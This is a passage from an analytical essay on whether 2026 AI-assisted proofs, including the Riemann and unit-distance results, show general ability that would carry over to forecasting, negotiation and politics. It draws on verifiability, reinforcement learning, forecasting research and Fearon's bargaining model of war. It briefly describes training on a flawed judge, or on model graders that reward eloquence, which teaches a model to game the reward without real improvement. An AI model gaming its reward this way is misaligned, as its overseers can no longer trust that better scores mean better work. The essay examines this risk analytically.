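The proofs themselves enter the case through an argument about the kind of system that produced them:

1. General-purpose language models produced the proofs, not programs built only to prove theorems.
2. A general-purpose model that solves such hard problems must be using abilities that are not special to mathematics.
3. Those abilities will therefore help it with politics too.

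The first premise holds up well for the unit distance result. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, aimed it at the problem, or given it extra software for searching through proof strategies. The company was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems.

For the Riemann proof, the premise is probably true but harder to check. Claude is a general-purpose language model, but International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that Alpöge's announcement did not specify the version. Anthropic used an unreleased research version for an earlier result on a related problem in August, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. Outsiders can't tell what special training the November version had.

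Alpöge also supplied part of the approach. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One step in that proof uses calculus that does not work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced the step with a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

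The second premise is the weakest. A general-purpose model may have learned many skills separately, in which case it could be very good at one and poor at another. Even within mathematics, performance is uneven. In February, Hassabis told an audience in New Delhi that models good enough to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad still made elementary errors (Observer, *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*, 2026).

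Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that AI methods have become much more general since Deep Blue. A variant of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, also broke records in chess, and the same approach worked for Atari video games. But DeepMind trained a new network for each game, so the learning method carried over without the skill at Go. This is good evidence that developers could train an AI to negotiate, but not that an AI trained to prove theorems can already do so.

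### The argument from shared skills

Another argument starts from what a long proof demands:

1. A hard proof requires planning, checking one's own work and keeping many constraints in mind.
2. Forecasting, negotiation and persuasion require the same things.
3. A model that gets better at them in mathematics gets better at them everywhere.
4. Progress in mathematics will therefore bring progress in politics.

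Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, says in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) that some of his proofs were exhausting because he had to keep so many things in mind and make them all fit. He says AI has an advantage there. Negotiating a treaty can be difficult in a similar way. If five countries share a fishery, a larger quota for one may break a promise to another, require more inspections and cause a third country's government to lose its majority. A negotiator who loses track of one of these effects may propose a deal that fails.

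AI companies make the same argument about science. OpenAI expects that the ability to keep a complicated argument coherent will help in biology, physics, materials science, engineering and medicine. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes many aspects of science as engineering plus mathematics. In Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), he predicts that within a year models could be "once-in-a-generation scientists for key scientific fields". Neither OpenAI's list nor Brown's prediction includes diplomacy.

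The step from mathematics to every other field is doubtful, because two tasks can both require "checking" and have little else in common. Checking a proof means asking whether each line follows from earlier ones, while someone checking a peace offer has to judge whether a general will feel humiliated by it, and may not find out until he walks away. Bubeck also thinks the models don't understand why they are working on a problem or how it fits into a larger programme, a weakness that matters for planning.

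The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that games such as Go and Diplomacy reward strategic reasoning, whereas real power comes from having the authority and trust to make many people cooperate. If intelligence means achieving one's goals in many domains, he argues, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. A reader replied that an AI with the right training data could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and could run as thousands of cooperating copies. This is a serious answer about what AI might become, but it depends on the right data, so it doesn't support the claim that skill in mathematics would be enough.

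### The argument from pretraining

The skills in a proof would be of little use in politics to a system that knew nothing about people. Language models know a great deal:

1. Pretraining has already given them knowledge of history, law and psychology.
2. What they lack is the ability to reason well with it.
3. Training in mathematics improves that ability.
4. Such training will therefore make them better at social problems.

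If this is right, mathematics training could have a large effect quickly, since the model would not have to learn politics from scratch. Legg found that a model's knowledge even covered the suburb of a small New Zealand town where he grew up. A model asked about a border dispute can draw on hundreds of earlier ones, and better reasoning might help it detect that the most famous one is a misleading comparison.

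The second premise is the most open to doubt, because models may lack more than reasoning. Some of what a negotiator needs to know is not in any text, such as the least favorable terms a government has privately decided to accept, and some of it changes during the talks. A diplomat who spends six months with a counterpart learns which threats are bluffs. Hassabis described current models in Observer as "kind of frozen and put out into the world", and Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that they can lose track of details in long conversations.

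Defenders can reply that human advisers also lack secret information, and that a model can reread its notes on every meeting. One that reasons well might partly infer the other side's hidden limit from the offers that side rejects. Bargaining experiments can measure how much it infers.

### The argument from limits already passed

The last argument concerns the record of the sceptics:

1. Experts named things that AI could not do.
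2. AI soon did several of them.
3. The remaining limits, including those on social skill, are of the same kind.
4. They will probably fall as well.

Nature reported that AI models could write proofs of three or four pages at most, and a Google researcher said that a hundred pages was beyond them at the time. But the machine-written draft of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Anthropic did not expect in August 2026 that the methods Claude was then using would prove the hypothesis. The proof came three months later, although it may have used different methods.

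In July 2025 the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by Willison (2025), listed likely obstacles to high-quality mathematical research by AI: long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He thought many of the same obstacles kept AI from doing other jobs. If so, overcoming them in mathematics should help elsewhere. The proofs suggest large gains in planning and consistency. They are much weaker evidence of progress on unclear rewards, because a computer can check a proof. Unclear rewards are a central difficulty in politics, so the argument is weak there.

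Sceptics can also point out that optimists have a poor record. In the 1960s the AI researcher Marvin Minsky predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, but it took about three decades. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that for 25 years he has heard that a little more data would solve the remaining problems next year. Past mistakes on both sides are a reason to distrust confident predictions, but they can't show which limits will last.

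### What the view predicts

If one general ability carries over, models that improve at mathematics should also give more accurate probabilities for elections and wars, until only irreducible error is left. Strong models from different companies should also increasingly agree when they read the same news, as Yudkowsky and Soares's account implies. Agreement alone would be weak evidence, though, because the companies train their models on much of the same text.

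In negotiation, a stronger model should get better results in bargaining games it has never seen, and find more agreements that benefit both sides. The researcher has to tell the model what to aim for, because otherwise a poor score might reflect a different goal rather than a lack of skill. In persuasion, a stronger model should predict more accurately which argument will convince a particular listener, and so persuade more people, even if its developer never trained it to do so.

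One failure would not refute the view. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects AGI to remain jagged, meaning better at some tasks than others, but with a rising minimum standard on almost any intellectual task done at a computer. Stronger evidence against the view would be several generations of models that got much better at mathematics while their scores stayed flat on social tests where skilled people still did far better. The evidence would be stronger still if those scores rose only after developers trained the models on the social tasks themselves. Giving extra mathematics training to one of two copies of a model can test this more directly than comparing generations.

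In Legg's test for AGI, after a system passes a large set of ordinary human tasks, a team with full access to it spends months searching for a task that people can typically do and it can't. To test whether general ability carries over, a team could search in the same way for failures in bargaining, persuasion and judging motives. Supporters of the view would have to say in advance how many failures would change their minds, and how long those failures would have to last. Otherwise they could always answer that the next model will be general enough.

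## The case that skill is built domain by domain

On 22 November 2026, two days after Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, Elon Musk declared on X that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. Within hours, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" (quoted in NDTV, 2026). He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, whereas Musk has billions of hours of driving data and still no car with "level-5" autonomy. He also wrote that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do without training.

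Level 5 is a demanding standard. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) explains it as driving without human intervention in all conditions, which a teenager with 20 hours of practice could hardly manage either. One user replied to LeCun that driverless cars already carry customers and drive better than people. Another pointed out that the teenager had, in a sense, been training for 17 years. LeCun made this objection before the proof appeared. He told Musk in April 2024 that an AI smarter than people could learn to drive in under a day, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk*.

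Even so, driving is a good example of a task that is far easier than number theory for most people but has been harder for machines. If the order of difficulty differs that much, proving the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't show that a model can do everything people find easier.

LeCun blames the data, arguing in Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) that today's models are built around language, while data from cameras and robots is messier and harder to predict. He has a commercial interest in this argument, because his new company, which raised $1.03 billion in March, is developing "world models" that predict the consequences of actions. The argument also fits driving better than diplomacy, much of which happens in words. His point about imitation applies more directly to politics. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions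 Superintelligence Hype* quotes him saying that millions of hours of recorded driving should have let an AI learn by imitation, but have not. Diplomatic archives are also records of what people did, and a model might read all of them without learning to negotiate.

### Jagged capability

Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, coined the term "jagged intelligence" in 2024. He wrote that AI models' failures can be catastrophic and that it is not always obvious which tasks will cause them. The Indian Express gives an example from Anuradha Weeraman, a Sri Lankan engineer. When he told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, they told him to walk.

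Examples like this go out of date quickly. Models used to miscount the letters in "strawberry", but Karpathy says developers have since fixed that. He still cited a version of the car question in April 2026, but that was before the models behind the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs. The results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles without instructions that François Chollet released in March, also predate those models. An average person could solve all of the puzzles, while the leading systems of the time mastered none. Chollet concluded that AI has "a lot of different skills" but lacks general intelligence.

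In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) says AI's peaks in ability depend on whether a computer can check the answers and whether AI companies care enough about the task to train for it. In his example, GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5 after OpenAI added a large amount of chess to the training data. Some people took the improvement as a sign of general progress, but a rival's model with the same general ability and no extra chess data might not have improved as much.

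Karpathy (2025) concedes in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that people have uneven abilities too. But he says evolution shaped human brains for survival in a tribe, while developers shape models to imitate text, collect rewards on mathematics problems and win users' approval. If he is right, the human pattern of strengths is a poor guide to a model's.

### Cleverness and learning

In December 2025 Terence Tao doubted that current tools could reach genuine general intelligence, but thought that "artificial general cleverness" was becoming real. He used "cleverness" to mean solving broad classes of hard problems by partly improvised means, which might include chance, brute computation or tricks resembling ones in the training data. He wrote that cleverness and intelligence correlate somewhat in people but are "much more decoupled" in AI tools, which developers often optimise for cleverness.

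Tao distinguishes systems by how they reach their answers, so a correct proof doesn't show which kind of system produced it. A clever system can succeed despite producing thousands of bad ideas if a strict check such as Lean removes them. That is a reason to worry about tasks where nothing filters out the bad ideas. Tao only partly supports the domain-by-domain view, though, because he expects cleverness to work on a widening range of tasks.

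The security expert Bruce Schneier made a related argument about mathematics itself in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026). He sorted that year's results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques, and said AI had yet to build a substantial new theory, though he expected it to do so eventually. He wrote in August, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs. Mathematicians can't say whether AI has now built such a theory until they understand the Riemann proof.

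Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, attributes the weakness to how models learn. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares two students of competitive programming, in which people race to solve coding puzzles. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever likens a model to an extreme version of the first, because developers collect every puzzle ever set and then generate more to train it on.

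Sutskever anticipates the reply that evolution prepared people for such tasks. He accepts it for driving, since at the age of five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. The explanation works badly for mathematics and coding, which people also learn from few examples even though both are too recent for evolution to have shaped those abilities. He concludes that people may simply have a better way of learning, which he thinks developers can find.

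Sutskever's other evidence has held up less well. In November 2025 he described a model that fixed one bug by introducing a second, then fixed the second by bringing back the first. Karpathy says that with the following month's models, he couldn't remember the last time he had corrected their code. But this improvement doesn't refute Sutskever, because developers could have achieved it by giving the models more coding practice. A model that learns poorly can still become excellent at tasks it practices extensively, but it would struggle with tasks like negotiating peace treaties, where there are few examples to learn from.

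### How a reward becomes a skill

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever a model did in its better attempts, usually judged against its other attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model writes eight proofs of one theorem, and Lean gives each valid proof a 1 and each invalid proof a 0. If two are valid, the average is 0.25, so each valid proof scores 0.75 above average and each invalid one 0.25 below. Training then makes the steps in the two valid proofs more likely and those in the other six less likely.

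If all eight proofs fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, so it needs problems that it can sometimes solve. It also needs many of them, because each whole attempt gets only one score. Sutskever notes that an attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of steps, and in the simplest version of the method the model learns nothing until the attempt ends. The judge must also be right, because if it accepts a proof with a gap, training makes that kind of gap more common.

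Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, reduces these needs to three conditions. The model must be able to start the task over, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each one. When a task doesn't meet these conditions, he thinks the model can gain skill only in weaker ways, by imitating examples or through training on other tasks that might carry over.

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei turned the same idea into a prediction in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He starts with tasks that are much easier to check than to do, such as a sudoku. The Riemann proof is an extreme case. Alpöge and Claude worked on it for about six weeks, according to CzechCrunch's *Atomová bomba je proti tomu domácí úkol*, but checking it took a day at most. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is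 healthy would take years.

Wei proposes a law that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He lists five properties that make this training easier: people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely matches the answer's quality, and answers can be ranked instead of only passed or failed. He expects AI to have a "jagged edge" and be much smarter at verifiable tasks.

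The law gives a reason for optimism about some tasks but doesn't prove that models will fail at the others. Under the law, a model could still become good at treaties by reading history, or by benefiting in some way from its training in mathematics. The word "solvable" also makes the law hard to refute, since a defender can claim that any task a model failed had no solution. The law's claim about the speed of progress is easier to test.

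### Feedback from a proof, a forecast, a game and a treaty

The times in this comparison are illustrative. They assume one attempt after another, with no attempts running side by side.

| | Lean proof | Election forecast | Bargaining game | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a result | 10 seconds | 3 months | 10 minutes | 10 years |
| Results in a year | about 3.2 million | 4 | about 53,000 | 0 |
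| Form of the result | valid or invalid | who won | points | peace, war or something between |
| What one result reveals about quality | almost everything | very little | a good deal, against that opponent | little, and people dispute it |
| Fresh attempt from the same start | yes | only before the vote | yes | no |

Forecasters have to wait for results, and even then luck can hide a difference in skill over hundreds of forecasts, whereas Lean can tell a valid proof from an invalid one in a single check. Suppose a candidate's true chance of winning is 70 percent, and one forecaster says 70 percent while another says 60. Whenever the candidate loses, which happens three times in ten, the less accurate forecaster gets the better Brier score. The 70 percent forecast is better by only 0.01 on average, while the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.09 across elections.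 The average advantage would take roughly 340 such elections to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

A player's score in a bargaining game is exact, but it depends on the opponent. A stubborn player may do very well against someone eager to settle and get nothing against someone equally stubborn.

A treaty gives the worst feedback of the four. If fighting resumes after six years, the terms may have been bad, or a drought may have ruined a good agreement. If the peace holds, the two armies may have been too exhausted to fight. Nobody can rerun the talks with different terms, so even a perfect record of what followed would not show which clause caused the outcome.

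### Kind and wicked learning environments

People face the same difficulty when they learn from experience. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called an environment kind if feedback is plentiful, accurate and tied to the right action, and wicked if it is poor, misleading or missing. His example of a wicked environment is that of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for spotting typhoid early. The physician predicted the disease after feeling patients' tongues, and he was always right because his hands were spreading it.

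Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, made the idea more exact by comparing the setting where someone learns with the setting where they apply the lesson. The environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error, and wicked if the mismatch is systematic. The paper relates this approach to Edward Thorndike's theory of identical elements. One of its examples is a manager who hires only applicants with high test scores, so he never sees how the others would have performed. If the people he hires also get excellent mentors, their success makes the test look better than it is.

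A foreign ministry likewise sees how the agreements it signed turned out, but not how the ones it refused would have. If powerful states back some agreements with money and peacekeepers, those agreements may last regardless of their terms, and someone studying the record could wrongly credit the terms.

Election forecasting is a noisy but fairly kind learning environment, because luck gradually averages out over more elections. Treaties are a wicked one, and Hogarth and colleagues warn that larger samples might not help when the mismatch is systematic. They were writing about human judgement, but a model trained on the ministry's records would have the same gaps in its data. With enough historical data, a model might find some lessons that historians missed, but it couldn't recover outcomes that nobody observed.

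Wicked environments can sometimes be replaced. When Hogarth and Soyer let people experience simulated results of chance processes, their judgements became quite accurate on problems that people usually get wrong. AI developers can try the same thing by building a judge for problems that lack one.

### Training on resolved forecasts

Developers can test a model's predictions on past events that occurred after its training data ends. If the data ends in July, a developer who knows what happened in August can score the model's predictions for that month at once, without the three-month wait in the table.

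*Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (Thinking Machines, 2026) describes how Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?" Research agents first gathered background on each question. The model then made eight forecasts per question, and the training program rewarded each according to its Brier score. Eight forecasts almost never receive identical scores, so the model learns something from nearly every question, whereas it learns nothing from a theorem it fails to prove in all eight attempts. But what it learns from any single question can be wrong. If an event with a 20 percent chance happens, the forecasts that most overestimated that chance earn the highest reward, and only training on the thousands of other questions corrects the error.

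Mantic tested the model on questions from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. On a scale where answering 50 percent every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general models. This is like raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 65 percent to 69 percent. Without the background research and Mantic's forecasting tools, the gain from training was only 3 points. The training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, a period that includes the test, so the model may have picked up some hints about how related events turned out.

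Smaller models have gained from the same method. In *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model that matched or beat o1, a leading OpenAI model of late 2024. The quality of the training questions matters a great deal. *Curating the Future* (2026) found that training directly on questions generated from news reports made forecasts worse, but that careful selection made the same kind of material useful.

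These results show that AI can learn from messy political events, but they cover only part of what a government needs. A resolved question shows whether a ceasefire held, but not whether it would have held with a wider buffer zone. Ten thousand questions about ordinary news also cover few wars between great powers, and questions about 2040 cannot be resolved yet. Forecasts that change the outcomes they predict, such as a central bank's, raise the physician's problem again.

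### Games and model judges

Two copies of a model can practise negotiation as a game, bargaining over an invented trade deal thousands of times a night while a program counts the points. This meets all three conditions in *Verifiability*. But copies that practise only with each other may develop habits that fail with people. For example, they might learn to split every difference on the second offer, and a human opponent who noticed would start with an extreme demand. Using varied opponents reduces this problem. A harder problem is that somebody has to decide how many points each outcome is worth. In a real dispute, a minister may not know how many jobs a strip of land is worth, and may change his mind when the newspapers react.

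Models can also grade one another. Karpathy thinks developers can make almost everything verifiable to some extent, and suggests a council of language models as judges for writing. Such a council could check whether a peace plan names who will pay for disarmament, contradicts itself or breaks either country's constitution. But the judges have no more evidence than the model they are grading about whether the militias will hand over their weapons. If they all overrate eloquent plans, training on their grades will teach the model to write eloquently, even if its plans don't get better.

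For long tasks, Sutskever proposes a value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going while it is still under way. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and a negotiator might treat a cancelled meeting the same way. Such signs would let a model learn before the talks end, but only if they reliably predict the final result. In chess, millions of finished games can establish that link. A cancelled meeting is a less reliable sign, because delegations also cancel meetings as a tactic shortly before they sign.

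### What the view predicts

If skill is built domain by domain, political abilities should improve at very different speeds. Forecasting short-term events should come early, because developers can check forecasts against what happened. Bargaining scored by fixed point values should follow, and designing lasting settlements should come late, if at all. Scores should also jump when developers start to train on a task. A small model with that training should match a much larger one without it, as happened in forecasting.

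The forecasting results also contain evidence for the other side. Mantic's model narrowly beat large general models that, as far as Mantic knows, had no specific training in forecasting. The company attributes the rising scores of AI systems in a major Metaculus tournament mainly to better general models. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, an earlier version of the work behind *Curating the Future*, reports that training on forecasts also made a model less likely to invent answers to factual questions. The strict form of the view would not predict this small benefit outside the trained task.

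Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, offers a rival view in Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. He grants that models needed domain-specific knowledge, context and know-how in other fields, and argues that a lack of raw intelligence was not what held them back. If a lack of knowledge is the main obstacle, a strong mathematical model should negotiate well as soon as it is thoroughly briefed on a dispute. On Karpathy's account, it should still do worse than a similar model that has practised negotiating with feedback.

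The view would be seriously weakened if models kept improving at unfamiliar social tasks they had not been trained on, especially after extra training in mathematics alone. This is hard to show because companies keep most of their training data secret, so a defender of the view can always suspect that the data included relevant practice, as GPT-4's included chess games. Public benchmarks add to the difficulty because, according to Karpathy, AI companies build training tasks close to whatever the benchmarks measure. A convincing test would need a model with published training data, and social tasks that the researchers had kept private until the test.

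## The case that social problems are limited by more than intelligence

According to the third view of the 2026 proofs, even a model that negotiated as well as it proves theorems might not end most wars or most poverty, because chance, secrecy, distrust and disagreement about aims would still limit what it could achieve.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor state part of this view as testable predictions. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

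The condition about self-interest matters because people give up nothing by telling a chatbot that it has changed their minds. In some tests the model tried to get people to give a £20 bonus to charity, but people often donate to charity anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that such tests show whether AI could talk someone into a dangerous act. They don't say how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as impatience, so it is unclear whether an AI that won only because it never tired would refute them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, says both predictions are already false or soon will be. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls the one about forecasting "a great test case".

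### Irreducible error

The prediction rests on irreducible error, which no forecaster could remove with the information available. Machines can far outdo people at chess because people calculate slowly and chance plays no part in the game. But the weather or a candidate's slip in the last debate may decide an election. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that skilled people already forecast such events about as well as anyone could. They have also examined the research that suggests otherwise and found major flaws in studies of civil war prediction, which a Carnegie Endowment podcast describes.

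The Brier score makes the idea exact. If an event has a true chance p and a forecaster announces q, her expected score is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If an event has probability p and a forecaster gives it probability q, her expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is irreducible, and the second comes from her own mistake. If a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning and she forecasts 60 percent, the irreducible term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and her mistake adds only 0.01.

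That minimum depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose that half of the candidates who seem to have a 70 percent chance really have a 90 percent chance and the other half have a 50 percent chance, and that local newspapers contain enough evidence to tell them apart. Someone who reads the newspapers can reduce the average error to (0.09 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.17. An AI can read the local press in every constituency, which no human team has time to do, so it might beat the best people even if they use everything they read very well. Nobody has measured how far the best people are from the minimum, so the prediction is a guess about that distance.

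### Marginal returns to intelligence

Factors other than chance can also limit results when intelligence is plentiful. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, examines them using an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring another pilot. He suggests asking similarly about the marginal return to intelligence, which is how much a little more intelligence would improve a result if everything else stayed the same. He lists five things that can keep this return low: the speed of the outside world, missing data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from people (such as laws and habits) and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them.

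Mukunda's October 2026 column in The Korea Times uses Amodei's question to argue against the most ambitious forecasts for AI. He writes that people apply intelligence first where feedback is fast and clear, so the remaining problems are those where intelligence helps less. He also cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which implies that speeding up one part of a process tends to move the bottleneck elsewhere. In the 100-day river dispute, even instant analysis would make the talks only 1.25 times as fast.

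Mukunda's evidence that returns fall over time is less decisive. He reports that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But the industry found those researchers, and the chips kept improving. Copying an AI model is also much easier than training another engineer.

Narayanan and Kapoor's example of electricity is closer to social problems. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, because factory owners had to rebuild their factories around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers before they gained much from it. New knowledge about society can take just as long to acquire, because it may require experiments on people, and societies limit how fast anyone can run those. For example, a government cannot test ten tax systems on the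 whole country at once.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

People react to forecasts, an effect social scientists call reflexivity. Their reactions can make a forecast come true. In an example from Mint, investors who expect a currency to fall sell it, and their selling makes it fall. Reactions can also make a forecast wrong. For example, an intelligence agency might have to announce whether rebels will attack a border town. If it predicts an attack, the army reinforces the town and the rebels stay away. If it predicts no attack, the army leaves and the rebels come. Either forecast turns out wrong, however clever the analysts are.

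A forecaster can allow for people's reaction, but people then react to the adjusted forecast, which may make it wrong too. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani described this regress in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), defending their earlier proof that a public forecast can still be correct. Suppose that inflation next year will be 3 percent plus 0.4 times whatever the central bank announces, because workers who expect higher prices ask for higher wages. If the bank announces 3 percent, inflation will be 4.2 percent, and if it announces 4.2, inflation will be 4.68, but if it announces 5, inflation will be 5. A forecast that is correct after people have reacted to it is called a fixed point. One always exists if the outcome changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes, and if both stay within the same fixed limits.

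Later results are mixed. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a forecaster can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence them. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) finds that even in a well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data. The two results use different models and standards of accuracy, so both can be true.

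An accurate forecast can also be of little use. In the border example, suppose the agency can announce a probability of attack. If it announces 0 percent, the true chance is 80 percent. The true chance falls steadily as the announced figure rises, reaching 20 percent when the agency announces 100 percent. The only accurate announcement is then 50 percent, which leaves the army as uncertain about an attack as about a coin toss.

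Either of two opposite forecasts about a shaky bank may prove correct if announced, because a forecast of calm keeps depositors calm and a forecast of a run starts one. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson, 2023) studies AI forecasters that influence the world and are rewarded for accuracy. If both forecasts would be equally accurate, that reward gives the AI no reason to prefer the one that saves the bank.

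A new policy can change behaviour even if nobody publishes a forecast. The economist Robert Lucas argued this in 1976 in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, and economists now call it the Lucas critique. Forecasters at the time estimated from past data how households and firms respond to events, then simulated new policies as if those responses would stay the same. Lucas objected that the responses depend on people's expectations, which a new policy changes. A model could therefore be good at short-term forecasts and useless for comparing policies.

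One of his examples is consumer spending. Following Milton Friedman, Lucas assumes that households spend a fixed share, k, of the income they expect to last. If a researcher compares past spending with past income, households will seem to spend this fraction of each extra dollar:

k × V(lasting) / (V(lasting) + V(temporary))

Here V is the variance of each kind of income. Suppose k is 0.9 and temporary income has had twice the variance of lasting income. The researcher will find that households spend 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3 of each extra dollar, or 30 cents. If the government then cuts taxes and everyone believes the cut is permanent, households will spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, three times the estimate. The estimate was correct for the past, when most extra income was temporary.

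The same can happen to a central bank. If the Reserve Bank of India raised interest rates after every rise in food prices, as Mint's columnist imagines, firms and households would learn to expect it. They might then change their prices and borrowing before the bank acted, which would make a model fitted to earlier years misleading.

More capable advisers can get around part of this problem. Economists responded to Lucas by building people's expectations into their models, and an AI could model those expectations in more detail. It could also test a policy under many assumptions about how people will react. The Mint column cites a study in which machine learning improved the estimates of food inflation available before the official figures came out. But no adviser can observe how people respond to a policy that nobody has tried, and those people may have equally capable advisers.

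### Why rational states can still fight

Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so two rational governments should prefer a settlement that gives each what it could expect from fighting, without those losses. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked what prevents them from reaching one.

In his model, states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a province that they could divide. A would win a war with probability p, and the winner would take the whole prize. Fighting would reduce A's payoff by a and B's by b. A can expect p − a from fighting, so it will accept any larger share. B can expect 1 − p − b, so it will let A have any share smaller than p + b.

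If p is 0.6 and the war would cost each side 0.1, A can expect 0.5 from fighting and B 0.3. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war. Such a range always exists if the states agree on p, can divide the prize and do not prefer gambles to safe outcomes.

Disagreement about p can eliminate the range. Suppose B believes A's chance of winning is only 0.3. B then expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war and will concede at most 0.4, while A still insists on at least 0.5. No deal exists whenever A's estimate of its own chance of winning exceeds B's estimate by more than the two costs combined. Here the estimates differ by 0.3 and the costs total 0.2.

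Better analysis could prevent some of these disagreements. Fearon points out that fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. If two general staffs have the same facts and still disagree, at least one is failing to cope with the complexity of the problem. He suggests that this failure may be a more important cause of disagreement about military strength than secrecy. As evidence, he knew of no clear case in which leaders took an opponent's firmness as a sign that their own chances of winning were lower. If he is right, more capable advisers could help a great deal.

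Secrets are harder to deal with. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better military intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

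A government learns nothing from a rival's boasts, because a weak rival has as much reason to boast as a strong one. If the government demanded less whenever its rival claimed to be ready to fight, the rival would always claim it. On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had written three days earlier that some "blustering" from St Petersburg was certain. Governments can make a threat more believable by doing something that a bluffing government would be less willing to do, such as mobilising troops, but this can itself lead to war.

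Good reasoning can even favour risking war. Suppose both sides agree that A has a 0.6 chance of winning, but A does not know what war would cost B. A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the cost is 0.3 and a 40 percent chance that it is 0.1. B would accept a demand for 0.7 in either case. If A demands 0.9 instead, it gets 0.9 when B's cost is high and a war worth 0.5 when it is low, which averages 0.74. A therefore does better on average by demanding 0.9, despite the 40 percent risk of war. Reliable information about B's cost could change A's choice, but more skill at calculation would not.

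Even states with no secrets may be unable to trust each other's promises, since no world government enforces them. Suppose A would win with probability 0.6 if both sides attacked at once, 0.75 if A attacked first and 0.45 if B did, and that war again reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Both sides would do better under a deal giving A a share of 0.6 than in a war in which they attacked at once. But A could expect 0.65 from a surprise attack instead of the 0.6 it gets under the deal, and B could expect 0.45 instead of 0.4. Each side therefore has a reason to break the agreement and knows that the other does too.

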